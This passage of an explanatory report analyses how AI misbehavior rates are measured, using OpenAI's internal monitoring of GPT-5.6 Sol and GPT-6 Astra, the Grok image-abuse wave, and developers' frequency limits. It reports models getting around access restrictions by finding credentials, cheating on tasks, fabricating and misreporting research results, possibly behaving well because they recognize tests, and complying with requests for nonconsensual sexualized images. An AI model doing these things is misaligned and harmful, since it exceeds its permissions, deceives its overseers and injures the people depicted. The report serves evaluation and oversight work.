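OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks about a problem, and OpenAI's employees commonly use the highest levels. An agent that keeps looking for a way around an access restriction, instead of giving up, may eventually find somebody's credentials. OpenAI has also seen stronger effects when system prompts emphasize persistence.

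If both models ran with the same effort and prompts in the replay, the difference in their misbehavior rates still comes from their weights. But the size of that difference depends on these settings, so neither the rate nor the proportional increase necessarily applies outside OpenAI.

In this invented example, the figures are severe incidents per 100,000 sessions. Employees use high effort in 80% of their sessions and customers in 10%.

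| | Old model | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary effort | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Employees, overall | 8.8 | 25 | 2.8 |
| Customers, overall | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

If a developer measured only its employees' sessions, it would find that severe incidents had nearly tripled, while its customers would see them rise by about 60%. Customers might also differ from employees in ways the table doesn't include. An AI company's engineers work with unusually valuable code and many remote machines, so an agent can do more damage, but they may also notice problems sooner. OpenAI says its results mainly indicate risk inside the company and don't directly measure safety for outside users.

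Misbehavior rates can also change in different directions in different products. The same system card forecast that, in ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work less often than GPT-5.5. But in employees' coding sessions, OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one session, it wrote in a draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

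### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex.

Even at half of Sol's rate, Astra might not be an improvement on GPT-5.5. If Sol's rate was twice GPT-5.5's, Astra's would equal GPT-5.5's, and if Sol's was three times as high, Astra's would still be worse. Multiplying the ratios from two system cards is also risky, because the tasks differ and OpenAI has changed its severity scale before. The number of flags matters too, since a fall from 40 to 20 would be hard to attribute to chance, while a fall from 10 to 5 could plausibly be chance. A model that is better at recognizing simulated tools might behave well for that reason, so the result would be more convincing if real sessions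 confirmed it, as they did for Sol.

Outside users' sessions could soon provide a better test. OpenAI has extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. It also knows how many sessions its customers run, how long they last and which settings they use, so it could publish severe incidents per 100,000 actions for short and long runs and for each level of effort. If it did this for two successive models, people outside the company could estimate how much of a rise in incidents came from greater use of agents.

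## Grok's image editing in the winter of 2025–26: a new feature and a wave of abusive requests

In the winter of 2025–26, many users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures in public. These users wanted the harmful result, whereas when a coding agent deletes the wrong files, its user is usually the one who suffers. The number of incidents depended on how many people made such requests and how often Grok complied, but outsiders could count the pictures much more easily than they could measure either factor.

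### How the requests spread

Grok was already removing women's clothes in images posted publicly on X by May 2025, according to a 404 Media report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website. X users increasingly asked the @Grok account to undress people, and the requests escalated throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Late that month, X made editing much easier with a new tool that opened with one click on any image on X and did not require the owner's permission, according to Ynetnews' *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'*.

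On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's images using data from a company that collects X posts. Grok's X account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

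X seems to have introduced the button several days before Musk's post, so the feature alone probably didn't cause the surge. Publicity then brought in people who might not have thought to use it. But Grok may also have become more likely to comply. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) says the trouble began in late December, when Grok apparently started granting many requests to edit other people's pictures. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI changed the weights, the system prompt or the filters at that point. In Grok's 2025 system-prompt incidents, xAI at least said what it had changed (see "Model weights or system prompt: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5").

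### Estimates of the number of sexualized images

Several groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualized. Conger and colleagues had one AI model find images of women and another judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, classified a random sample with the help of AI. For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the episode, Bouchaud (2026) classified images with one of Google's Gemini models and checked 100 of them by hand.

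| | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | December 29–January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25–January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The first two shares, applied to all the images from each period, imply totals of about 1.8 million and 3 million sexualized images. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the share even higher, at 85%.

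Sampling error explains almost none of the disagreement. For a random sample of 20,000, the 95% margin on a share of 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 of the estimated 3 million images. Differences in definition explain much more. The Center counted swimwear as revealing clothing and included men. If women made up 81% of its sexualized images, as they did of the minimally dressed people in Bouchaud's sample, sexualized images of women would be about 53% of the Center's sample. The remaining gap of 12 points presumably comes from the different dates and from Conger and colleagues' deliberately cautious method.

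Sampling error matters more for the rarest and worst category, sexualized images of children. The Center found 101 in its sample and scaled that up to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A count of 101 has a 95% interval of roughly 82 to 123, so the total could be between 19,000 and 28,000 even if every classification was right. Bouchaud identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000, less than a third of the Center's share, though with a different definition and mostly earlier images. The scale was appalling by either count, but the true total may be lower than the Center's estimate.

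The Center also did not establish how many of the 3 million images were abusive. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that it did not look at the prompts or the original photos, or determine whether the people shown had consented. Some people were making joke images of themselves, as Musk did.

### Images, requests and the chance of success

Let $Q$ be the number of image requests, $a$ the share of them that are abusive and $c$ the chance that an abusive request succeeds. The number of abusive images is

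$$H = Q \times a \times c$$

Any of these factors could cause a 14-fold rise in $H$. Public data show only that the total number of images, abusive or not, rose about 14-fold, which almost certainly means that $Q$ rose steeply. Bouchaud's sample can't show whether the abusive share also rose, because it covers days before and after Musk's post.

The share of images that are abusive also differs from the share of requests that are. If $d$ is the chance that an ordinary request succeeds, the abusive share of the images is

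$$\frac{a\,c}{a\,c + (1-a)\,d}$$

If 53% of the images were abusive and Grok fulfilled abusive and ordinary requests equally often, then 53% of the requests were abusive too. If it instead fulfilled 90% of ordinary requests but only 30% of abusive ones, the same share of abusive images would mean that about 77% of the requests were abusive. Stricter filters can therefore lead people who see only the images to underestimate the share of requests that are abusive.

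Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) comes closest to measuring $c$ in public traffic. Its reporters reviewed public requests over ten minutes on January 2 and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more, or 27% in total. The true figure may be higher, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

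The reporters must also have seen only a small part of the traffic. The Center's estimate averages about 1,900 sexualized images every ten minutes, so even if Grok had fulfilled all 102 requests, they would have made up about a twentieth of that. The 27% shows that Grok often complied and often didn't, but it is not a reliable success rate for requests across X.

### The restrictions and what followed

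By January 6, X was limiting some prompts, but users were getting similar results by rewording their requests, according to *Follow-Up* (2026), a review by Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-detection software. On January 8 or 9, depending on the source, X restricted the @Grok account's image generation to paying users. Around January 14, it announced that nobody could use the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

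AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. It inferred that X had added safeguards. But the share fell before or just as X announced its block, and the paywall had also changed who was using the feature. Verified users, who pay X, accounted for 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterward.

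That change of users could in principle explain the whole fall. Suppose that 10% of verified users' images showed people in minimal attire before the paywall, and 61% of everyone else's did. The overall share would have been

$$0.22 \times 10\% + 0.78 \times 61\% \approx 50\%$$

Removing everyone else would then cut the share to 10% without any change in the model, the filters or the verified users' behavior. A difference that large between paying and nonpaying users seems unlikely, so new filters probably caused much of the drop in the share. AI Forensics could test this by calculating the earlier share for verified users alone. The number of images would have fallen by 78% if verified users had kept generating them at their earlier rate and nobody else had subscribed.

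The restrictions covered public posts by the @Grok account but reportedly not the Grok assistant inside X, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website also still let people generate sexual content in private. None of the estimates in the table would have captured what someone did after moving from public replies to the app. Rules later came to differ by country as well, so a worldwide rate for Grok now depends partly on where its users live. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that by October, xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users from generating pornographic content in the standalone chatbot.

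### How a few abusers can move the total

Suppose that an assistant writes a million replies a month and causes 100 incidents, half of them in response to abusers, who receive only 10,000 of the replies. If the number of abusers doubles, their incidents rise from 50 to 100 and the total from 100 to 150. The rate rises from 10 to about 14.9 per 100,000 replies, although the model treats every request as it did before. In general, if abusers cause a share $h$ of incidents and their number is multiplied by $m$, the total is multiplied by

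$$1 + h(m-1)$$

Banning half of the abusers would cut the total by a quarter, again without any change to the model. The reduction would last only until the banned users opened new accounts.

The number of incidents also varies more by chance when a few users cause many of them. If 100 incidents come from 100 unconnected users, the standard error is about 10. If ten users cause ten each, and the number of such users varies by chance, the standard error is about 32. Chance could easily explain a jump from 100 to 150 in the second case, but not in the first, so a developer should report the number of accounts responsible as well as the number of incidents.

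The Grok wave involved many people. The 20,000 images that Bouchaud collected came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 images each. That average understates how much they used Grok, because the sample included only a small share of the images. Even at the pace before the surge, Grok would have posted about 277,000 images in those eight days. If the sample was random and everyone was equally active, each user in it must have made nearly 30 images for repeats to be so common. But Bouchaud doesn't describe the sample as random, and collecting posts in clusters would also pick up the same users repeatedly. The figures cover everyone who made images, so they don't measure how concentrated the abuse was.

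Abusers also copy one another. When the musician Julie Yukari protested on X about the pictures Grok had made of her, other users asked for more explicit ones, Reuters reports. Public replies make such copying easy because onlookers can see which requests work. Suppose every successful image inspires two new requests. If 40% of requests succeed, each request leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the requests die out. If 60% succeed, each leads to 1.2, and the number grows until people lose interest or X intervenes. A modest change in how often the model complies can therefore cause a much larger change in how often people ask, so it is hard to attribute the surge to users alone.

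Some abusers are organized. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the message board 4chan, covered 3,661 threads over 41 days. In the community it studied, some people request images of particular targets and others make them. People in such a community have good reason to share which tools work and to stop using those that no longer do.

In an invented example, two assistants each receive 1,000 abusive requests a day. The strict one fulfills 5% of them and the lax one 50%, so together they produce 550 abusive images a day. Then 800 of the strict assistant's daily requests move to the lax one.

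| | Requests before | Abusive images before | Requests after | Abusive images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict assistant | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| Lax assistant | 1,000 | 500 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Both | 2,000 | 550 | 2,000 | 910 |

The strict assistant's count falls by 80% and the lax one's rises by 80%, though neither assistant has changed. If the lax developer later tightened its filters, some of these requests would return to the strict assistant, and its safety team would see the count rise suddenly even though its own product was the same. No published figures show how many people moved to Grok from other services that winter, or where they went when X restricted it.

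### Fixed attack prompts and live traffic

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing every version of a model on the same set of abusive prompts. The result then doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or which model they choose.

Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot, rather than Grok's X account, by submitting clothed photos of themselves and each other and asking for sexualized or humiliating versions. They often added that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases between January 14 and 16, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical prompts they were given. This is much better evidence of a difference between the products than any comparison of their live traffic, because differences in who uses each product can't explain the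 result.

In the same week that minimal attire fell below 10% of the public account's images, the chatbot complied with 82% of the reporters' requests. Grok was still producing such images outside the public account, so the improvement on X most likely came from the paywall and from filters on that account.

The test is weaker evidence of change over time. In a second batch, on January 27 and 28, Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases, or 67%. A difference this large from the first batch would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the reporters may not have used the same prompts both times. Some requests were follow-ups within a conversation, so the results were not fully independent.

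Fixed sets of test prompts have their own bias when developers build them from past failures, as OpenAI did for its Challenging Prompts. A model's replies vary, so some of those prompts drew a bad reply partly by luck and would not draw one from the old model on a second attempt. The developer should therefore run the old model on the set again instead of assuming that it fails on every prompt.

A fixed set of test prompts also becomes outdated, because developers train against the attacks they know about and attackers look for new ones. A set from early 2025 might contain no photographs, because few people were then asking Grok to edit them. Conger and colleagues found that after X's January block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in some other close-fitting clothes, so a test that asked only for bikinis would have overstated the improvement.

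To see how misleading an old set has become, a developer can collect fresh attacks and run both sets on both versions. These invented figures are the shares of attacks that succeed:

| | Old attack set | Fresh attack set |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 45% |
| New version | 5% | 38% |

The fall is 88% on the old set and 16% on the fresh set. The old set overstates the new version's improvement because its developer had those attacks in mind. The fresh set understates it because attackers kept only the prompts that worked on the new version. The real improvement in resistance probably lies between the two. The developer can run this comparison only if it has kept the old version, including its filters and system prompt.

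Neither set measures how many people will attack the product, so a developer still needs live traffic to learn how much harm occurs. The UK media regulator Ofcom has used both kinds of evidence. According to its *Transparency notice*, it gathered information from X about the company's processes and tested Grok on X with its own accounts in February and March 2026.

### Responsibility when the weights stay the same

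Proof that Grok's weights never changed that winter would not show that users alone were to blame. AI Forensics argues that the abuse was foreseeable because users did not have to get around any safeguard; they asked in plain words, and Grok complied. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Reuters that the group had warned in August 2025 that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized."

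X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. A person who asks for a sexualized picture of a stranger is responsible for asking, but X also made asking easier. Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years on niche websites and Telegram channels, where they usually took some effort or money to use. X put one beside every photo on a large social network, made it free and published the results.

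Standardization would give the wrong answer here, because the feature and its publicity helped create the abusive requests. An analyst who held the mix of requests fixed might find that Grok was no more likely to comply with a request to undress someone in a photo in January than in November. That finding would help engineers decide whether to retrain the model, but it would leave out much of the harm the launch caused. So it matters a great deal which rate should trigger a developer's commitments (see "Deciding whether a misbehavior limit has been crossed: a worked example").

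European law already covers the launch as well as the model. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to its platform, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not announced a decision when she wrote in December 2026.

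In Britain, the separate legal roles of X and xAI have limited the inquiry. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12 but decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties, including in how it assessed the risk of illegal content.

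## Deciding whether a misbehavior limit has been crossed: a worked example

A hypothetical developer has promised to act if its assistant's misbehavior rate exceeds 100 incidents per 100,000 turns, but has not specified whether it means the crude or the standardized rate. It releases a new model while people are moving from chat to agents, with the same numbers as in the first chat-and-agent example (see "How a misbehavior rate can change when the model does not"). The crude rate rises from 58 to 129, which is over the limit. On the old traffic mix, the new model's standardized rate is 43.5, a quarter lower than the old model's 58.

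### The case for each rate

The crude rate measures how often users encounter misbehavior, whatever the cause. They now encounter an incident in 129 of every 100,000 replies. Someone whose files were deleted by an agent isn't helped by the fact that the previous model's agents deleted files more often. The crude rate also requires no strata or reference mix, so the developer has fewer chances to pick a flattering calculation. The developer is responsible for more than the model's weights, because it also decides when to launch agents and what they can do without permission.

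The standardized rate measures whether the model got worse, which is a separate question from whether the limit was crossed. A developer who confuses the two could choose the wrong remedy, such as restoring the old model. If people kept using agents as much as they do now, the old model would have 172 incidents per 100,000 turns, 43 more than the new model.

Harmless use can also easily dilute the crude rate. Suppose the developer puts its assistant into a weather app, where it causes no incidents. Once the app accounts for more than 22.5% of all turns, the crude rate falls from 129 to below 100, even though the same number of people lose their files.

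However, a rate standardized to the old mix doesn't measure how often misbehavior occurs in current traffic. If agents grew to nine tenths of the developer's traffic, the crude rate would climb to 271.5, but the developer could still report 43.5.

The crude rate is therefore the right measure for a promise to limit the misbehavior that people encounter, and a crude rate of 129 breaks that promise. The developer can respond by changing the product, for example by making agents ask before they delete anything or by opening them to new customers more slowly. For a promise not to release a model that behaves worse than its predecessor, the right measure is a standardized rate or a replay. The new model keeps this promise, at 43.5 against the old model's 58. A fixed limit such as 100 suits the first promise better. The second needs a comparison with the old model, because the absolute level of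 a standardized rate depends on the mix that the developer chose.

Neither promise protects the people who use agents. The misbehavior rate for agent use was 400 with the old model and is 300 with the new one. Both are above 100, but the overall rate didn't show this because it included chat traffic. A developer that wants to protect these users has to set a separate limit for agent use.

The promise also needs a rule for handling random variation. If the developer grades 100,000 turns a week and the true rate stays at 90, the measured rate will exceed 100 by chance in about one week out of seven. With a million graded turns a week, such false alarms would almost never happen.

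### Frequency limits in real commitments

xAI (2025) set two frequency limits in its August 2025 risk management framework. To be deployed, a model had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Both limits apply to sets of test questions rather than to a population of users, so they are in effect limits on standardized rates, with the question set as the reference mix.

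Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI wrote that this rate did not raise serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. The AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the limit had no exception for intended use and that xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking it.

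xAI may have been right that the score mattered little for programmers. In one MASK question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. But xAI defended the release by appealing to a traffic mix that its limit had never mentioned. The model card also acknowledges that people could use the model for general chat.

Whether a model crosses a limit on a benchmark can also depend on the mix of settings. Microsoft's model catalog page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate on MASK of 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without. If a share $s$ of questions used reasoning, the overall rate would be $0.63 - 0.16s$, which is below a limit of 1 in 2 only when $s$ exceeds about 81%.

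xAI (2025) kept both limits in a December revision of its framework. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect in June refers to thresholds without repeating those figures, and it rests the final decision partly on an "overall judgment" of the evidence.

A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets a frequency limit. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting separatism to invading privacy. Under its test method, the model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions that call for refusal and no more than 5% of those it should answer. As with xAI's limits, the population is a set of test questions.

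The Chinese standard fixes only part of the mix of questions. The main test bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000, these minimums account for 1,130 questions, and whoever builds the bank chooses the topics of the other 870. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 20% of questions on the 17 risks and 2% of questions on the 14. It fails 9.7% of the bank and passes if all 870 questions are about the 14 risks, but it fails 17.5% and does not pass if they are all about the 17. The bank must also change at least once a month, which keeps it current but makes monthly results hard to compare.

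A model can misbehave more or less often on a test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being tested, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. Such a test is therefore more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how often either one will misbehave.

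Other commitments use severity or capability instead of frequency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as xAI quotes it, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards once a model's capabilities reach a "High" or "Critical" level. Traffic mix matters less for these thresholds, but they don't cover frequent, smaller harms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before each stage of use, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back.

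### When the reference mix decides the answer

The new model in the invented case misbehaved less in both chat and agent work, so its overall rate falls under every reference mix. Suppose instead that it had cut the chat rate from 20 to 10 but raised the agent rate from 400 to 440.

| Reference mix | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chat, 10% agents | 58 | 53 |
| 60% chat, 40% agents | 172 | 182 |

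The new model has a lower misbehavior rate than the old one on the old traffic mix and a higher rate on the new mix. The two models' rates are equal when agents make up 20% of traffic, because the new model's rate is 40 higher on agent turns and 10 lower on the other 80%. The choice of mix also determines whether the limit is crossed, since both models' standardized rates are below 100 on the old mix and above it on the new one.

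The right traffic mix depends on the decision. To choose a model for the coming year, the developer should use the traffic it expects that year, which here means many agents. To find out whether the people it served before the release would have been better off with the new model, it should use the old mix. If it calculates both results and they differ, it should publish both.

A developer can sometimes avoid choosing between the two models. Because chat and agents are separate products, it could run the new model in chat and keep the old one for agents. With 60% of turns in chat and 40% in agents, that would give 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 400 = 166 incidents per 100,000 turns, fewer than either model would cause alone.

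Any fixed mix becomes outdated, including the set of production conversations OpenAI uses to compare models. A developer can replace its reference mix on a schedule and report results on both the old and new mixes at each changeover, much as statisticians do when they update the basket of goods in a price index.

### Rules for strata

The developer should define its strata before the release, because if it can choose them after seeing the results, it can often choose strata that give the conclusion it wants. In an earlier example, splitting agent traffic into short and long sessions changed the finding from an improvement to a deterioration.

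It should also avoid stratifying on anything the model influences. Conversation length is a tempting choice because long conversations go wrong more often, but a model can make conversations longer. In this invented example, the new model is more engaging:

| | Share of turns, old model | Share of turns, new model | Rate per 100,000, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 80% | 50% | 20 |
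| Long conversations | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| All conversations | 100% | 100% | 36 with the old model, 60 with the new |

If the same people had brought the same requests to both models, the new model would have raised the misbehavior rate by two thirds by making their conversations longer. An analyst who stratified by conversation length would then find no change in either row and wrongly conclude that the new model was no worse.

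Better strata are based on facts that exist before the model's first reply, such as the product, account type, country and topic of the opening message. The model can still affect these facts, because a more capable model can attract people to a different product.

Very small strata produce unreliable rates. A stratum with 5,000 turns and a true rate of 100 incidents per 100,000 turns would contain about five incidents, and chance could easily halve or double that number. The developer should announce in advance a minimum stratum size and which strata it will merge if one falls short.

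A new product has no earlier rate. Suppose the developer also launched a browsing agent that now receives 5% of all turns and has 600 incidents per 100,000 turns. The standardized rate would be 43.5 however badly the browsing agent behaved, because the old mix gives it no weight. Using the coding agent's old rate as a baseline would be a guess. The developer should report the browsing agent separately, with its own rate and the 30 incidents per 100,000 turns that it adds to the crude rate. Those 30 incidents count toward a limit on the misbehavior people encounter. To learn whether the new model misbehaves more or less than the old one when browsing, the developer could test both models in the browsing agent.

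### A randomized staged rollout

In a randomized staged rollout, a developer gives the new model to a small random group of users, compares them with a random group still using the old model, and enlarges the new model's group if nothing goes wrong. Such a rollout could show why the invented developer's crude rate rose from 58 to 129.

| What drew people to agents | Rate in the old model's group | Rate in the new model's group |
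|---|---|---|
| A coding tool open to both groups | 172 | 129 |
| The new model itself | 58 | 129 |

In the first case, both groups do the same work and the new model cuts misbehavior by a quarter. In the second, only the people with the new model start using agents, so the release more than doubles the rate. In both cases, a before-and-after comparison would show a rise from 58 to 129.

The number of turns needed depends on how rare the incidents are. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rates as fractions of turns, each group needs about

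$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{r_1 + r_2}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

turns. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall from 50 to 37.5 per 100,000, the fraction equals 56,000 and $n$ is about 440,000. The developer would expect roughly 220 incidents in one group and 165 in the other. A fall of the same proportion takes many more turns to detect when incidents are rarer:

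| A 25% fall, per 100,000 turns | Turns needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 400 to 300 | 55,000 |
| From 50 to 37.5 | 440,000 |
| From 20 to 15 | 1.1 million |
| From 4.6 to 3.45 | 4.8 million |

The last row starts from the rate of extremist content in GPT-5.4's traffic.

These figures assume that incidents are independent, but they often cluster by user. If each user has $m$ turns and $\rho$ measures how alike one user's turns are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the developer has to multiply $n$ by

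$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 turns per user and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 860,000 turns from 43,000 users, and more if a few heavy users account for many of the turns. The developer should also assign each user to one model instead of assigning turns individually, because otherwise one model would continue conversations that the other had begun.

Releasing in stages limits the harm from a bad release. The first stage can be small because, without clustering, about 47,000 turns in each group are enough to detect a doubling from 50 to 100. But each extra check of the results adds another chance of a false alarm, so the developer needs a stricter standard of evidence at each stage.

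Like any trial, a rollout misses people who join because of the new model, and it may end before users have adapted to the model or attackers have found its weaknesses. Like a replay, it also misses very rare failures. A rollout measures the difference between two models, so it can't show whether the crude rate exceeds 100 unless the people in it use the assistant the same way everyone else does.

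Randomized experiments also disrupt users, so companies tend to keep them small. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small experiment combined with replay can be enough to identify each model's average performance. The experiment shows how people's outcomes depend on the replies they receive, without the bias from users choosing their own model. The replay shows which replies each model would have given. The company's ordinary logs only make the estimate more precise, and no amount of them can replace the experiment if people who choose different models also judge replies differently.

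This approach is most useful when the outcome depends on the user, for example whether code worked in that person's project. It adds less to a good replay when a grader judges misbehavior from the text alone. Jin and Syrgkanis's proof covers only single replies, because in a longer exchange a user's hidden traits shape the later messages. The proof therefore does not apply directly to agents or to harm that builds up over a conversation.

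### Negative control outcomes

A negative control outcome is a measure that the new model should not affect, but that would differ if the people being compared were different. The hypothetical developer could use the share of its users who were under 18 when they signed up. If that share was 4% before the release and 9% afterward, the user base must have changed, because a model can't change anyone's age. In a randomized rollout, a gap that large between the two groups would mean the random assignment had failed.

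API customers who kept the old snapshot could serve as another control. If their misbehavior rate rose by 30% in the same weeks, the new weights could not have caused that rise. The developer would have to look for something that affected both models, such as a new jailbreak or a change in the grader.

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) used negative controls on simulated users, which are language models that play people. They gave each simulated user an age and sex taken from a real person, then had it talk to an assistant about a book or film. The assistant praised the work in one version of the experiment and criticized it in the other. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked how likely the user was to read or watch the work and asked about control traits such as race, citizenship and political party.

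A book recommendation doesn't change a real person's race or citizenship, but the simulated users' answers to the control questions often differed between the two versions. The language model had filled in missing details about its character to suit the conversation, so the two assistants were in effect talking to different people. Lin and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of answers by finding how much the share of users giving each answer differed between versions, adding up those differences and halving the total. If 40% of users support one party in the first version and 55% in the second, and everyone else supports the other party, the distance is 0.15.

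The researchers found substantial differences in most of the models they tested. Describing the simulated users in more detail often reduced these differences, especially when the details concerned the subject of the experiment. In a survey experiment, however, adding general facts such as income and education at first made the differences larger for several models.

This problem applies to the simulated conversations that Anthropic uses to test how Claude handles suicide and self-harm. If one model's replies lead the simulator to play a more desperate person, that model faces a harder test. The detailed descriptions that Anthropic's experts write should reduce the problem. A few control questions at the end, such as how old the user is or how long they have been unwell, could show whether it remains.

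A useful control must vary with the hidden differences between users but not be affected by the model. These requirements can conflict. The model can't change a user's country, but country may have little to do with emotional reliance. The share of users who mention depression is more relevant, but a warmer model may encourage people to mention it. In small samples, the control will also differ somewhat by chance. A shift in the control is good evidence that a comparison is unfair, but it doesn't show how large the error is. The groups may also differ even if the control stays the same.

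### Preventing convenient explanations

A developer that has just measured a rate of 129 has a strong motive to find an adjustment that brings it below 100. Two of the three most obvious reference mixes would do that, and the developer could give a respectable reason for choosing either one. The new model's rate is 43.5 on the old mix and 86 on the average of the old and new mixes, where agents make up 25% of traffic.

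The developer could also get back under the limit by revising the grader's instructions. If the grader then flagged a quarter fewer replies, the measured rate would fall from 129 to 97. The revision might even be an improvement, if the grader had been flagging harmless replies under the old instructions.

The best protection is for the developer to publish the method before the release, including the unit of use, the strata, the reference mix, the sample size, the rule for chance, and the exact grader and its instructions. If the developer later finds a mistake, it can report the results both as planned and as corrected, as OpenAI's researchers did with their preregistered GPT-5.4 forecasts. Running the old and new graders on the same replies would show how much of the fall from 129 to 97 came from the new instructions.

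Outsiders also need a table counting the turns, incidents and responsible accounts for each model and stratum, so that they can recalculate the rate for any mix of strata and apply Kitagawa's formula.

Such a table would not include incidents the grader missed. If the grader caught only half of them, another 129 would remain in every 100,000 turns. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged turns would expect to find about one missed incident, which is too few to estimate how often the grader misses them. An outside reviewer would have to check many thousands of turns, or use a second grader to pick out suspicious ones for people to read.

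OpenAI began giving outsiders more access in November 2026, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see evaluation data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. But OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They may therefore not cover misbehavior counts from customers' traffic.

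Apollo's terms would suit an audit of those counts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Critics consider the program too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An auditor could check a misbehavior rate without those messages, but might need them to learn whether employees had tried five reference mixes before publishing one.

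Reports of individual incidents can't replace counts. OpenAI began publishing such reports regularly in September 2026 and warned that they are not evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide which cases need further investigation, although OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria for disclosure.

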